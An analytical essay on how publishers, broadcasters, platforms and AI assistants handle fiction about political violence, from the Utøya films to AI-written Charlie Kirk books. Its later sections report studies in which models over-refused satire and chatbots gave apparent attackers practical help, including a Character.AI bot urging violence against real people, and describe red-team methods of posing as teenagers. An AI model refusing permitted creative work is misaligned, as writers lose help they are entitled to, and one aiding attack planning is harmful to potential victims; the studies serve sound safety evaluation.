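A publisher may still cancel a book after it passes legal review. In 2006 an imprint of HarperCollins was about to release *If I Did It*, O.J. Simpson's supposedly hypothetical first-person account of the murders of his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ron Goldman. Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned HarperCollins, cancelled it after a public outcry. The Goldman family won the rights in bankruptcy proceedings and published the book in 2007 with their own commentary, over the objections of Nicole Brown's sister. The killings weren't political, but the book is about as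 close to the gunman's monologue as commercial publishing has come. Simpson's account was much the same in both editions, which differed mainly in who published them and who received the money. A model reading the text could not have detected either difference.

Publishers have seldom needed a rule about how soon after an attack they should release fiction about it, because a novel normally takes a year or more to get from contract to bookshop. Writers who use an AI assistant and publish online don't have that delay.

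### What British broadcasters owe to victims

*Section eight* (2021), the privacy section of British regulator Ofcom's code for television and radio, includes a practice (8.19) on programmes about past events that caused trauma, including crimes. Broadcasters should try to reduce the potential distress to victims and relatives, and this explicitly applies to dramatic reconstructions and factual dramas. As far as is reasonably practicable, they should tell surviving victims and the immediate families of those featured about the programme and when they intend to broadcast it, even if everything in it is already public.

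The practice requires broadcasters to inform families but not to get their permission, and sets no waiting period. A broadcaster can depart from it for a good enough reason, such as a public interest that outweighs the family's privacy. Failing to follow the practice breaches the code only if it leads to an unwarranted infringement of privacy.

British broadcasting law lets families make a privacy complaint on behalf of a relative who has died, which defamation law does not. In 2019 a gunman from a dissident republican group killed the journalist Lyra McKee during a riot in Derry, and the BBC later broadcast footage of her dying without telling her family first. Simkins' *BBC footage of dying journalist Lyra McKee ruled highly intrusive* explains that the complaint was made on behalf of McKee herself. The programme was factual, so the ruling doesn't show how Ofcom would treat a scripted version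 of the same scene.

A drama with invented characters can still fall under these rules. Ofcom considered practice 8.19 when a woman complained about *Scott & Bailey*, an ITV police series with fictional detectives. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, ITV admitted that the plot drew on real crimes, including the murder of the woman's father, but denied that this breached the code.

Ofcom's *Section seven*, on fairness, says that dramas should not portray facts, events or people in a way that is unfair to an individual or organisation. Ofcom's *Guidance notes on Section Seven* suggest making clear to audiences whether a drama reconstructs actual events or is only loosely based on them. Channel 4 asks programme makers to think about who the content is likely to affect, and how, before deciding whom to consult.

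The BBC has to follow both sections and has stricter rules of its own. Under its Editorial Guidelines, drama producers should notify real people who have a significant role, or their surviving near relatives, and seek their cooperation where possible. Producers who want to go ahead against those people's wishes need approval from senior editors before the commission. The BBC normally gives that approval only if the portrayal is fair, rests on substantial evidence where practicable, and serves a clear public interest.

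The historical scene passes easily, since Lincoln's last undisputed descendant died in 1985. The invented plot would probably fail, because there can't be good evidence that the minister ordered a bombing he or she never ordered. The gunman's monologue could pass if the writers worked from court records and told the families, though many families would still hate it.

### Two films about Utøya and a musical about Luigi Mangione

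On 22 July 2011 the far-right extremist Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo and then shot dead 69 more at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. Two feature films about the attack came out in 2018. Erik Poppe's *U – July 22* follows a teenager through the shooting, and Paul Greengrass's *22 July*, made for Netflix, also covers the survivors' recovery and the trial.

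*How Soon Is Too Soon for a Movie of Real-Life Trauma?* (Rogers, 2018) reports that Poppe and his writers interviewed more than 40 survivors. Some members of the national support group for victims worried that it was too early for a film. One victim's mother told Poppe that she would never forgive him if he made the film about something else, such as love or hope. The group's leaders gave their blessing after he explained his plan for a pared-down film about the victims.

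Poppe's main character, Kaja, is invented. He told Screen International that he used fictional characters so that parents wouldn't watch the film wondering whether they were looking at their own child. Several survivors advised him on set, and he said he would have abandoned the film without their support. He also held private screenings for survivors and families before the premiere.

Consultation didn't win everyone over. In an article for Norway's national broadcaster, one survivor accused Poppe of turning "my life's nightmare into popular entertainment". Renate Tårnes, who had hidden in a café on the island, was sceptical before seeing the film but relieved afterwards, because she felt the filmmakers understood what she had been through.

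The Greengrass film met more organised opposition. News in English's *Thousands protest new film on Utøya* reports that more than 20,000 people joined a campaign against it during production. Vegard Løkken, who started the campaign, feared that the film would make Breivik more famous, and thought nobody should make such a film for another 40 or 50 years. Some victims' families and the head of Labour's youth organisation also criticised the film. Netflix said it had been in contact with the support group.

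*Luigi: The Musical* appeared far sooner after the killing it refers to. Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was shot dead in Manhattan on 4 December 2024. The show opened in a 49-seat San Francisco theatre on 13 June 2025, while his accused killer, Luigi Mangione, was awaiting trial. In the show, Mangione shares a cell with the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and the music producer Sean "Diddy" Combs, an idea its four comedian writers had after noticing that all three men were in the same Brooklyn jail.

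The producers of a musical about Luigi Mangione said that it was "not a celebration of violence of any kind" and offered their sympathy to Thompson's family, in a statement that Common Dreams published. André Margatini, one of the writers, told NPR that the show was less about the crime than about the public's response to it (Al-Kassab, 2025, *A musical about Luigi Mangione sells out theaters*). Mangione's character sings that he no longer knows what was worth it. Bonos (2025) reports in *Inside the Luigi Mangione musical that's playing to sellout crowds* that a voice at the start of each performance tells the audience that the show is satire and is protected by the First Amendment.

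CBS News' *Satirical musical based on Luigi Mangione opens in San Francisco* reports that on opening night, a woman in the very small theatre asked what better way there was "to honor him" than a musical. She saw the show as a tribute even though the writers had said plainly that they weren't celebrating Mangione and had given him doubts. Her reaction is a problem for any rule based on how a work treats violence.

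Critics objected for different reasons. The Fox News host Laura Ingraham complained that murder was "now supposed to be funny". Chris Peterson, founder of the theatre site OnStage Blog, wrote before the premiere that the show crossed a line, basing part of his case on the press release. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s critic saw the show and called it terrible, objecting to its quality as much as its timing.

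The show also treated Mangione as the killer when he had pleaded not guilty. He admitted shooting Thompson only in August 2026, when he pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges, according to CP24's *Luigi Mangione’s state murder trial is postponed after federal guilty plea* (2026). By then the musical had played in Edinburgh and New York. The writers were right about who did it, but someone who writes a monologue for a suspect in the first week after an attack may have the wrong person.

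| Work | Time since the attack | Contact with victims or relatives | The killer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U – July 22* | Six years and seven months | Interviews, advisers on set, private screenings | Kept in the background |
| *22 July* | Seven years and two months | Contact with the support group | A main character |
| *Luigi: The Musical* | Six months | A public statement of sympathy | The title role |

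Time alone doesn't explain the reactions, since the film that came out later drew the larger protest. Norwegians seem to have cared more about whether a film would give Breivik attention. That isn't certain, because Poppe kept his production quiet until shortly before filming, and a Netflix film by a famous British director was more likely to attract protest. Still, a fixed waiting period would have treated the two films alike. Some of the survivors also warned Poppe that if he waited until everyone felt ready, it would be too late.

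### Amazon, Wattpad and Archive of Our Own

Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, lets anyone sell a book without an agent or editor. Its content guidelines have no general rule against fiction about real people, but they exclude hate speech, books that advocate terrorism, and anything else Amazon considers inappropriate or offensive. The last category is so broad that an author can't tell in advance whether Amazon will accept a book with a sympathetic gunman.

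Since September 2023, authors have also had to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images and translations. They must declare text that a tool wrote, even if they edit it heavily, but not text they wrote themselves and used a tool only to improve. A novelist who asks an assistant for a gunman's monologue therefore has to declare it even after rewriting every sentence. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between writing a killer's speech and tidying one. Amazon introduced its rule as a disclosure to the company, not as a label for customers, so it does little to help readers who want to know what they are buying.

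Archive of Our Own, a nonprofit fan-fiction site, allows "real person fiction". Under its terms, writing such a story is not harassment in itself, and this usually holds even if the real person dies or suffers in the plot. But it may become harassment if the author deliberately brings the story to that person's attention, for example by using the site's feature for dedicating a work to another user. The site would therefore allow the falling-statue poem, but sending it to the leader might count as harassment.

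This is similar to how American courts treat threats, where the connection between the text and its target matters more than the name. It also suits a site whose volunteers couldn't judge the tone of millions of stories. The Archive asks authors to tag graphic violence and major deaths, or to state that they have chosen not to use warnings, and lets readers decide what to read. It has allowed AI-generated works on the same terms as others.

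Wattpad, a commercial site with many teenage users, also hosts fiction about real people but is stricter than the Archive about material that promotes violence. Its best-known success, Anna Todd's *After*, began there in 2013 as a story about the singer Harry Styles. The character became Hardin Scott when Simon & Schuster published the story as a novel. The publisher, which had money and a legal department, had good reason to make the change, although the fan site had not needed it.

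### The books about Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. Within hours Amazon was selling an e-book called *The Shooting of Charlie Kirk*, whose subtitle called it a comprehensive account of the attack, its aftermath and America's response. The listed author was Anastasia J. Casey, but Putterman (2025), in *AI-generated book about Charlie Kirk assassination wasn’t published before the shooting*, found no sign that she existed.

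Amazon's page gave the publication date as 9 September, the day before the killing. People on X took the date as evidence that somebody had planned or staged the assassination, and one asked who Anastasia J. Casey was. Amazon told PolitiFact that a technical problem had caused the wrong date and that the book had gone on sale late in the afternoon of 10 September. Amazon removed the book for breaking its content rules.

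Amazon didn't say publicly which rule that was. In its statement, which Tereszcuk reproduces in full in *Fact Check*, the company said only that it removes books that don't follow its guidelines. Putterman notes that the listing didn't appear to disclose the use of AI, but the author may still have told Amazon, whose rule doesn't require authors to tell shoppers. Tereszcuk ran the book's description through an AI detector, which put the chance that AI had written it at 92.8 percent. Such tools make mistakes, and the speed of publication is better evidence of AI use, since hardly anyone can write a comprehensive account of an event in an afternoon.

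Other books appeared too. According to UnHerd, one promised to describe "the quick arrest of the Charlie Kirk shooter" before the police had identified a suspect. Pixel Envy's *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that an AI-generated biography on sale since February 2025 became a bestseller after Kirk's death, and that Amazon withdrew it after dozens of scathing reviews.

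All of these books were sold as fact, so they are poor evidence of what fiction does. Presenting the premature arrest as a plot point would have made it a guess instead of a false report. But it wouldn't have helped with the conspiracy theory, which depended on the date. A novel about Kirk's assassination dated the day before it happened would have looked at least as suspicious. A rule against fiction about public figures, like the one in Claude's apps, also might not have stopped any of these books, because the person who ordered them could have asked for a news summary.

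The episode shows that a retailer can do little by checking titles after release. Amazon took down the most notorious one within about a day, but by then screenshots of the date were circulating on their own.

### How Meta and YouTube treat violent jokes

Meta's rules on violence and incitement, which cover Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibit threats of deadly violence against anyone. Meta's definition of a threat includes hoping for violence as well as announcing it. The rules make exceptions for people who condemn a threat or raise awareness of one. Meta also bans glorifying certain attacks, such as terrorism and mass murder, and the people who carried them out. A persuasive monologue in the voice of a mass shooter could break that rule even if the user labels it "a short story".

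Meta's exception for satire covers only posts that mock or criticise the thing that would otherwise break the rules. A poem that ridicules people who want a leader dead clearly fits. A poem that ridicules the leader by having someone kill him may not, because it targets the leader rather than the violence. The poem with the falling statue is safer mainly because nobody in it commits violence.

YouTube's rules apply to written fiction when someone reads a story aloud or films a script. The company makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. Its harassment policy allows insults in scripted satire, stand-up comedy and music, but saying "I was joking" doesn't automatically exempt a video. Since January 2024, YouTube has banned videos that realistically simulate victims of well-known deadly attacks describing how they died. A writer could give a murdered senator's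 ghost a monologue in a short story without breaking YouTube's rules, but a video of it read in a clone of her voice might break them.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, has had to decide how literally to take violent political language. In *Iran Protest Slogan*, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in which Ali Khamenei's beard forms a fist gripping a chained woman. The caption used the Persian phrase "marg bar", literally "death to", against him and his government. Meta removed the post, then restored it as newsworthy once the Board took up the case. In January 2023 the Board ruled that the post hadn't broken Meta's rules. It considered the target as well as the phrase, and thought the same words about the novelist Salman Rushdie would mean something different, given the religious decree calling for his death and the recent attempt to kill him.

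*Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* tested the same idea in a country where political leaders had recently been attacked. In January 2024 a Threads user replied to a post about a fundraising scandal by calling the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, a tax evader and telling him to drop dead. A gunman had assassinated former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, and a man had thrown a pipe bomb at Kishida in 2023. Those attacks made Meta's caution understandable, but the Board still read the post as an insult. It also asked Meta to explain whom it counts as the "high-risk persons" its rules protect more strictly.

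The Oversight Board decision most relevant to creative writing is *UK Drill Music* (2022). London's Metropolitan Police had asked Meta to review an Instagram post with a track by the rapper Chinx (OS), because they thought the track's reference to an old shooting could provoke retaliation. Meta removed the post as a veiled threat. The Board told Meta to restore it, finding too little evidence of a credible threat in the lyrics. The Board also obtained police figures showing that officers had made 286 requests to platforms about music in one year. All of them concerned drill, and 255 led to removals.

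Those figures don't prove that the police were wrong about any particular song, and the Pennsylvania judges in *Knox* had good reasons to treat one rap as a real threat. But when every request concerns one genre, the people in that genre get much closer attention than, say, crime novelists. In its decision, the Oversight Board also recommended that Meta adopt a formal, transparent process for handling all government requests to remove content.

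The Board has also wanted violent political speech taken down, as in the case of a 2023 speech by Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who threatened his opponents with beatings. He had the power to carry out the threat, unlike the Iranian with the cartoon or the Japanese voter. That difference explains the rulings better than how violent the language was.

### Which of these norms suit a private draft

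An assistant works at an earlier stage than any of these organisations except the publisher. It usually shows a draft to one person, who may never release it. Some of the organisations' norms still make sense then.

The questions in a legal read carry over best to AI writing tools. An assistant can write the monologue and mention that the receptionist is identifiable or that the suspect hasn't been tried, which takes the writer a few seconds to read. It can't replace the lawyer, who reads the whole book and can ask to see the author's sources. An assistant can also apply the Archive's distinction between writing about people and bringing the story to their attention, provided the user reveals the plan. For example, it can treat a request for a poem about a minister's death differently from a request for the same poem as an email to her office.

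Clear labelling matters at the drafting stage because some of the confusion begins there. Someone who asks an AI assistant for a full account of a shooting two hours afterwards is asking for facts that nobody has yet. The assistant can report what is known and leave gaps, or write fiction that is labelled as fiction. If it mixed the two and presented everything as fact, the result would resemble the Kirk books.

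The person who decides to publish has to inform the families, not the AI assistant. An assistant can't invite grieving parents to a private screening, and a message from a chatbot about a stranger's unfinished novel would upset them for no benefit. An assistant also can't easily apply the platforms' tests of context. The Board could examine the post, the replies and the political situation in Tehran, while an assistant may get a single line asking for a slogan.

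A waiting period is especially unsuitable for drafts. Poppe had worked on his film for more than three years when it premiered, so he must have started well under four years after the attack. If an assistant had refused to help with scripts about Utøya for the first five years, it would have obstructed the film that Tårnes was relieved to see. The time between the attack and the release is what matters to families, and the assistant doesn't know how long that will be when a writer asks for help. Often the writer doesn't know either.

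An AI assistant has more information about a book when it also publishes it. Some assistants can operate a browser and fill in forms, so a user could ask one to write a book about that morning's assassination, invent an author and upload it to Amazon by the afternoon. The assistant would then have the title, the sales description and the supposed author's details as well as the text, along with the information that release was minutes away.

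## What assistants do with violent satire and with users planning attacks

In one 2026 study, language models refused more than nine in ten requests for violent political satire or for arguments justifying political violence. In another, popular chatbots helped users who seemed to be planning attacks about three times out of four. Assistants may therefore refuse satirists more often than people who seem to be planning attacks, although the studies tested different products in different ways.

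### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

In March 2026 the Oversight Board's researchers sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two concerned violence. One was for theoretical justifications for violence against an authority or institution, and the other was for a satirical poem depicting or endorsing such violence. The other five were for a protest flyer, a non-violent satirical poem and three yes-or-no opinions.

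The researchers adapted each request to ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of their rulers, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States do not. Each place had four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government in general. The researchers sent each version to each model five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, including 2,000 for the violent poem. They received 13,524 responses; the other requests failed for technical reasons.

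Software sorted the responses into refusals and fulfilled requests, and agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a fresh sample. Any response that avoided the task counted as a refusal, so a gentle poem written in place of a violent one probably counted as one, even if a comedian could have used it.

Models refused 94 percent of the violent requests about the five permissive places and 92 percent of those about the restrictive ones. Most models were close to refusing everything:

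| Model | Share of violent requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini | More than 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% |

Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash have nearly the same total but tended to comply with different requests. Gemini 3 Flash justified violence 46 percent of the time, using ideas such as the right to revolution, just war and tyrannicide. Judging from its total, it wrote the satirist's violent poem only about one time in ten. Grok wrote the poem 35 percent of the time, more than any other model, and the justification 18 percent of the time. It was also the only model for which the country made a clear difference, refusing 61 percent of violent requests about permissive places and 89 percent about restrictive ones.

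The political subject doesn't explain these refusals. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every non-violent flyer and poem the researchers asked for, and GPT-5.2 refused fewer than a quarter of them.

A rule about names doesn't explain the refusals either. Half of the violent requests were about an institution or a whole government, not a person. Even if every violent request that a Claude model fulfilled was in that half, the model would still have refused about 94 percent of the requests in it. The Board didn't publish separate figures for named leaders, so a name may have made some further difference.

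Models also cited rules about names that they didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and in one refusal wrote that it makes no such material about any political figure in any country. But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. This is discouraging for the hope that a rule about names will make an assistant even-handed.

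Claude's tendency to refuse came from the models themselves, most likely from training, and not from the clause on public figures in the system prompt for Claude's apps. The researchers reached the models through an API and used their own system prompt, which told each model to be helpful and to follow the user's instructions exactly. They also switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters. So the comedian who left the Claude app for a comedy-writing site running on Claude Opus 4 would have avoided the clause but might still have been refused, unless the site's own prompt helped.

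### What the refusal figures leave open

The request for a poem covered both depicting violence and endorsing it, and many rules, including OpenAI's, treat those differently. A model that declined because the request mentioned endorsement may have been following its maker's policy, so the 94 percent figure should not be read as the rate at which models wrongly refuse satire.

The refusals to justify violence are harder to defend, at least where the question was theoretical. John Locke's argument for resisting tyrants is in any university library, and OpenAI's rule on extremism allows factual discussion for education. But the researchers asked about current leaders and governments, and a model has more reason to be careful about making a case for violence against a serving president than about summarizing Locke.

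Real writers also usually describe the project, paste in earlier pages or ask for changes to a first attempt. The Board's requests included none of this, and all were in English. The companies have since replaced these models, Anthropic with several generations up to Claude Fable 5.2 and xAI's successor with Grok 4.7, so the figures describe the spring of 2026 better than the end of that year.

### The test with users who seemed to be planning attacks

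The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN on the other study, published in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues.

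Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes conversations in which the user's first two messages suggested that he had violence in mind and the next two asked for help. In one example, he complained about bullies and asked about famous school shooters, then asked for a map of a particular school and a nearby place to buy a gun. The researchers collected 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot.

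The chatbots gave practical help in about 75 percent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 percent. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that only My AI and Claude refused in more than half of cases. Claude refused 49 out of 72 times (68 percent) and discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses, so it must occasionally have discouraged users while still giving some help.

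In one case, Claude refused to answer a question about where to buy a knife in Dublin, which a cook or an angler could also ask. It listed the user's earlier questions about revenge, school stabbings and the layout of a school, and said the pattern was the reason for its concern. Most of the other chatbots treated the knife question more or less as if it stood alone.

Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT. If so, two products built on one company's models gave quite different results, probably because of Snap's own instructions or filters.

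The 75 percent figure counts a wide range of answers as "practical help", from a campus map or an office address that anyone could find with a search engine to much worse answers about weapons and explosives. Helping a boy find his way around a school he has talked about attacking is a failure, but it adds less to the danger than technical advice does. Gizmodo thought the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour. The assistants might also have responded differently to an adult's account.

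OpenAI and Google responded to the CCDH findings by saying that they had already introduced newer models. Meta said it had fixed the problem, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot. OpenAI's response is a fair objection to quoting the figures as current. However, in May, Mother Jones (2026) published a reporter's check in which ChatGPT still failed. The reporter opened a new account in about a minute, asked for a shooting practice schedule and then dropped increasingly obvious hints about an attack. ChatGPT adapted the schedule to include people running around screaming. This is only one reporter's experience, but it came months after the CCDH test.

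### Role-play on Character.AI

CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it encouraged violence in seven responses. Users talk to characters on this site, and the researchers chose Gojo Satoru, a sorcerer from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*. When they asked how to punish a health insurance executive, Gojo told them to find the chief executive and use their "technique", meaning a magical power, or a gun if they didn't have one. The site's filter intervened only after this text had appeared. In another conversation, the character gave the address of a political party's headquarters and asked whether the user was planning a raid. MobileSyrup reports that it also suggested beating up Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate.

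The sorcerer was advising the user, not another character, and the senator was real, so its recommendation of violence differs from one made within a cartoon. None of the four sample requests has that structure. Even in the most persuasive version of the monologue, the gunman tells readers what he did and why, whereas the sorcerer told the user what to do next.

Some Character.AI bots are closer to the monologue. In December 2024, Futurism found dozens modelled on real mass killers, and Character.AI deleted the ones Futurism's reporters had named. The same investigation found bots that imitated murdered schoolchildren. In March 2026, a simple keyword search turned up more bots modelled on killers, including 24 made by one account. Most used the killers' real names and photographs, and many cast them as a boyfriend or a misunderstood friend. Character.AI's terms already banned excessively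 violent material and the promotion of violent extremism.

Few of those killings were political, but the bots are a good test of the rules for fiction. A ban limited to living public figures would allow bots of the Columbine killers, who are dead, and of their victims, who were never famous. Judging how the fiction treats its subject works better, because a bot that invites users to love a mass murderer is easy to judge. The format also matters, because a bot keeps agreeing for as long as a lonely teenager wants to talk, while a monologue has a fixed end and the reader can put it down and think about it. Since October 2025 the company has limited long conversations for minors.

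### Comparing the two studies

The 94 percent refusal rate and the 75 percent assistance rate measure different things. The Board's researchers sent single writing requests to bare models and counted evasive answers as refusals. CCDH's researchers held short conversations with consumer products, with whatever system prompts and filters those had, and counted useful facts as assistance. Many of the model versions probably differed too.

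It is safer to compare the companies' positions within each study:

| Company | Violent writing refused (Oversight Board) | Apparent attackers (CCDH and CNN) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 97% | Claude refused 68% of the time |
| OpenAI | More than 97% | ChatGPT usually helped |
| DeepSeek | More than 97% | DeepSeek usually helped |
| Google | 96% (Pro), 72% (Flash) | Gemini usually helped |
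| Meta | 91% | Meta AI helped 97% of the time |

Anthropic was strict in both studies. The other four companies had models that refused most of the violent writing, but their chatbots usually helped the apparent attackers. This suggests that strictness about fiction is not a good sign of safety.

A likely explanation is that models respond more to the wording of the latest request than to the purpose of the conversation. "Write a satirical poem depicting violence against the president" mentions violence explicitly, whereas a model can only recognise the danger in a question about knife shops in Dublin by connecting it to earlier messages. If so, a company could make its assistant refuse even more poems without making it better at recognising an attacker.

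That remains an inference, because neither study gave both tasks to the same model in the same product. Researchers could easily do so by sending each app the falling-statue poem, the version with the hotel and the date, a confused monologue and a persuasive one, and then holding the attacker's conversation. Before starting, they would decide which requests each company's published rules allow. They could then also measure how often an assistant refuses fiction that its maker permits, the figure that matters most to novelists.

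### The case for refusing early and telling the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at a school, five of them students, and shot herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI described that decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but didn't find "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a police referral. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says nearly a dozen employees argued over whether to report her. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, she later opened a second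 account. OpenAI now says it would have reported the first account under its current rules.

People who want companies to act sooner can point out that OpenAI had information the police lacked, and that its only response was one she could undo by signing up again. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, said he wanted companies to alert the police whenever they had the chance, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on online harm. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, objects to relying on age limits because they don't establish what a company should do once its systems detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

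CCDH makes the same argument about refusals. In its summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, it says that the guardrails exist and that most companies choose not to use them. Claude's results give this some support, because it refused two-thirds of the time and other companies can't easily claim that refusing is impossible.

The most detailed demands came from American prosecutors. On 3 December 2026 a group called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, and 21 prosecutors signed. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) sets out what they asked for:

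- Chatbots should withhold information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to get a gun without a background check.
- If a user shows an interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should enter a "crisis protocol" that the user can't reverse by calling the conversation role-play.
- People should review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team.
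- Companies should publish their firearms policies in one place and keep auditing them.

The prosecutors argue that chatbots mirror what users tell them and so can validate an impulse to kill. Of their proposals, the crisis protocol matters most for fiction. It is sensible for a user who says he wants to shoot his boss and, after a refusal, falsely claims he was writing a novel, but much less so for a novelist whose first message is a line of dialogue without quotation marks and who could then never explain that it was fiction.

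In September 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Victims' families sued them separately. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. The province is suing under California law, which has required therapists since the 1970s to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens.

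On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argues it has no such duty because it isn't in a psychotherapist's position. The company also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively.

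If those numbers are right, the model seems to have often recognised what it was dealing with, which helps OpenAI. But it hurts OpenAI that refusals alone did not stop her, and that her account contained a very long record of warnings, including 1,800 refusals, a total few novelists would reach.

### The risk to crime writers

Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. He said a writer exploring a murder plot, for example, could be wrongly flagged if the threshold is too low. In the same article, which Dominican Republic Post republished in *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), the civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes said that forcing companies to build a surveillance system probably went too far for her, but that the concern about mass killings was not easy to dismiss.

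A hypothetical example shows why thresholds matter. Suppose a million people ask an assistant for violent fiction in a year, and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one writer in a hundred will flag about 10,000 writers. If it still catches nine but wrongly flags only one writer in 10,000, it will flag about a hundred writers, or eleven for every attacker it catches. Human reviewers can clear most of these writers, but only by reading their drafts.

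A mistaken report to police can do real damage because it may bring armed officers to someone's door, and even a report that ends well is unpleasant. In August 2026, Anthropic told San Francisco police about a user who had allegedly claimed to own a rifle and to have the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his sights. The user said he was joking, and police neither charged nor detained him. Anthropic's caution is understandable because the message combined a named target with a weapon, but a satirist might write something similar.

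OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* disclosed in August 2025 that the company's staff review some conversations and may go to the police. Users were furious, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. OpenAI said at the time that it didn't report cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI now says it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. It has also loosened its test for such a risk, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack in one conversation. Global News reports that OpenAI made this change several months before the row over Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI also says it trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical and political talk of violence from real-world planning.

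OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, which suggests that an ordinary thriller writer is unlikely to be reported. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown of the figure. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the people referred were dangerous and how many were writing a book. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

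In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argues that companies should be more open about their safety rules rather than be made to report more users. That would help novelists, who could at least find out what triggers a review. It would do less to protect a town when a company has already seen warning signs of an attack there.

### New limits on writing about past attacks

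OpenAI announced further restrictions on 30 October 2026, which may affect writers more often than the police will. ChatGPT will give less specific answers about earlier massacres and their perpetrators, even when other websites have the same facts. It won't reconstruct such an attack, including which weapons the killer used and how he got them. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, quotes the company as saying that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking".

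A screenwriter writing a film about the Utøya massacre would therefore get less help with the facts of the attack, and explaining the purpose would make no difference. OpenAI's announcement refers to questions about attacks and doesn't mention fiction, so the assistant might still write a scene if the screenwriter supplied the facts. The scene of Booth shooting Lincoln should be unaffected, because few people would call the shooting of one man a mass attack.

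These limits depend on a text's subject, whether or not the text praises the killer. They fit badly with the rest of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which goes by how a text treats its subject. The likely reason for them is the risk of imitation, since an accurate account of what worked for one attacker could help the next, even if its tone is disapproving.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. The company hasn't defined the warning signs. A crime novelist in the middle of a book thinks about murder every working day and could reasonably be described as fixated on it.

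### Telling a draft from a plan

People sometimes use a fictional framing to seek harmful instructions, so an assistant can't treat the word "novel" as proof of innocence. It has to look for other signals, and a few are fairly informative:

| Signal | In a draft | In a plan | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational detail | It only has to convince a reader | It has to work | Some thriller writers pride themselves on accuracy |
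| A real target's movements | The author can invent a hotel and a date | The user needs the true, current ones | Reporters and biographers need true ones from the past |
| Grievance or intent | It belongs to a character | The user states it as his own | Many people write fiction because they are angry |
| Direction of the conversation | It returns to scenes and characters | It moves to shops, routes and buildings near the user | Authors also do research |

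Operational detail is probably the most useful of these, because a story rarely needs it. A reader can't check whether a fictional bomb would explode. If a user rejects every version of a scene except one with working quantities, the scene is no longer what the user wants. The assistant can leave out the detail and write the rest. An honest author loses very little this way, and the assistant doesn't have to decide whether she is honest.

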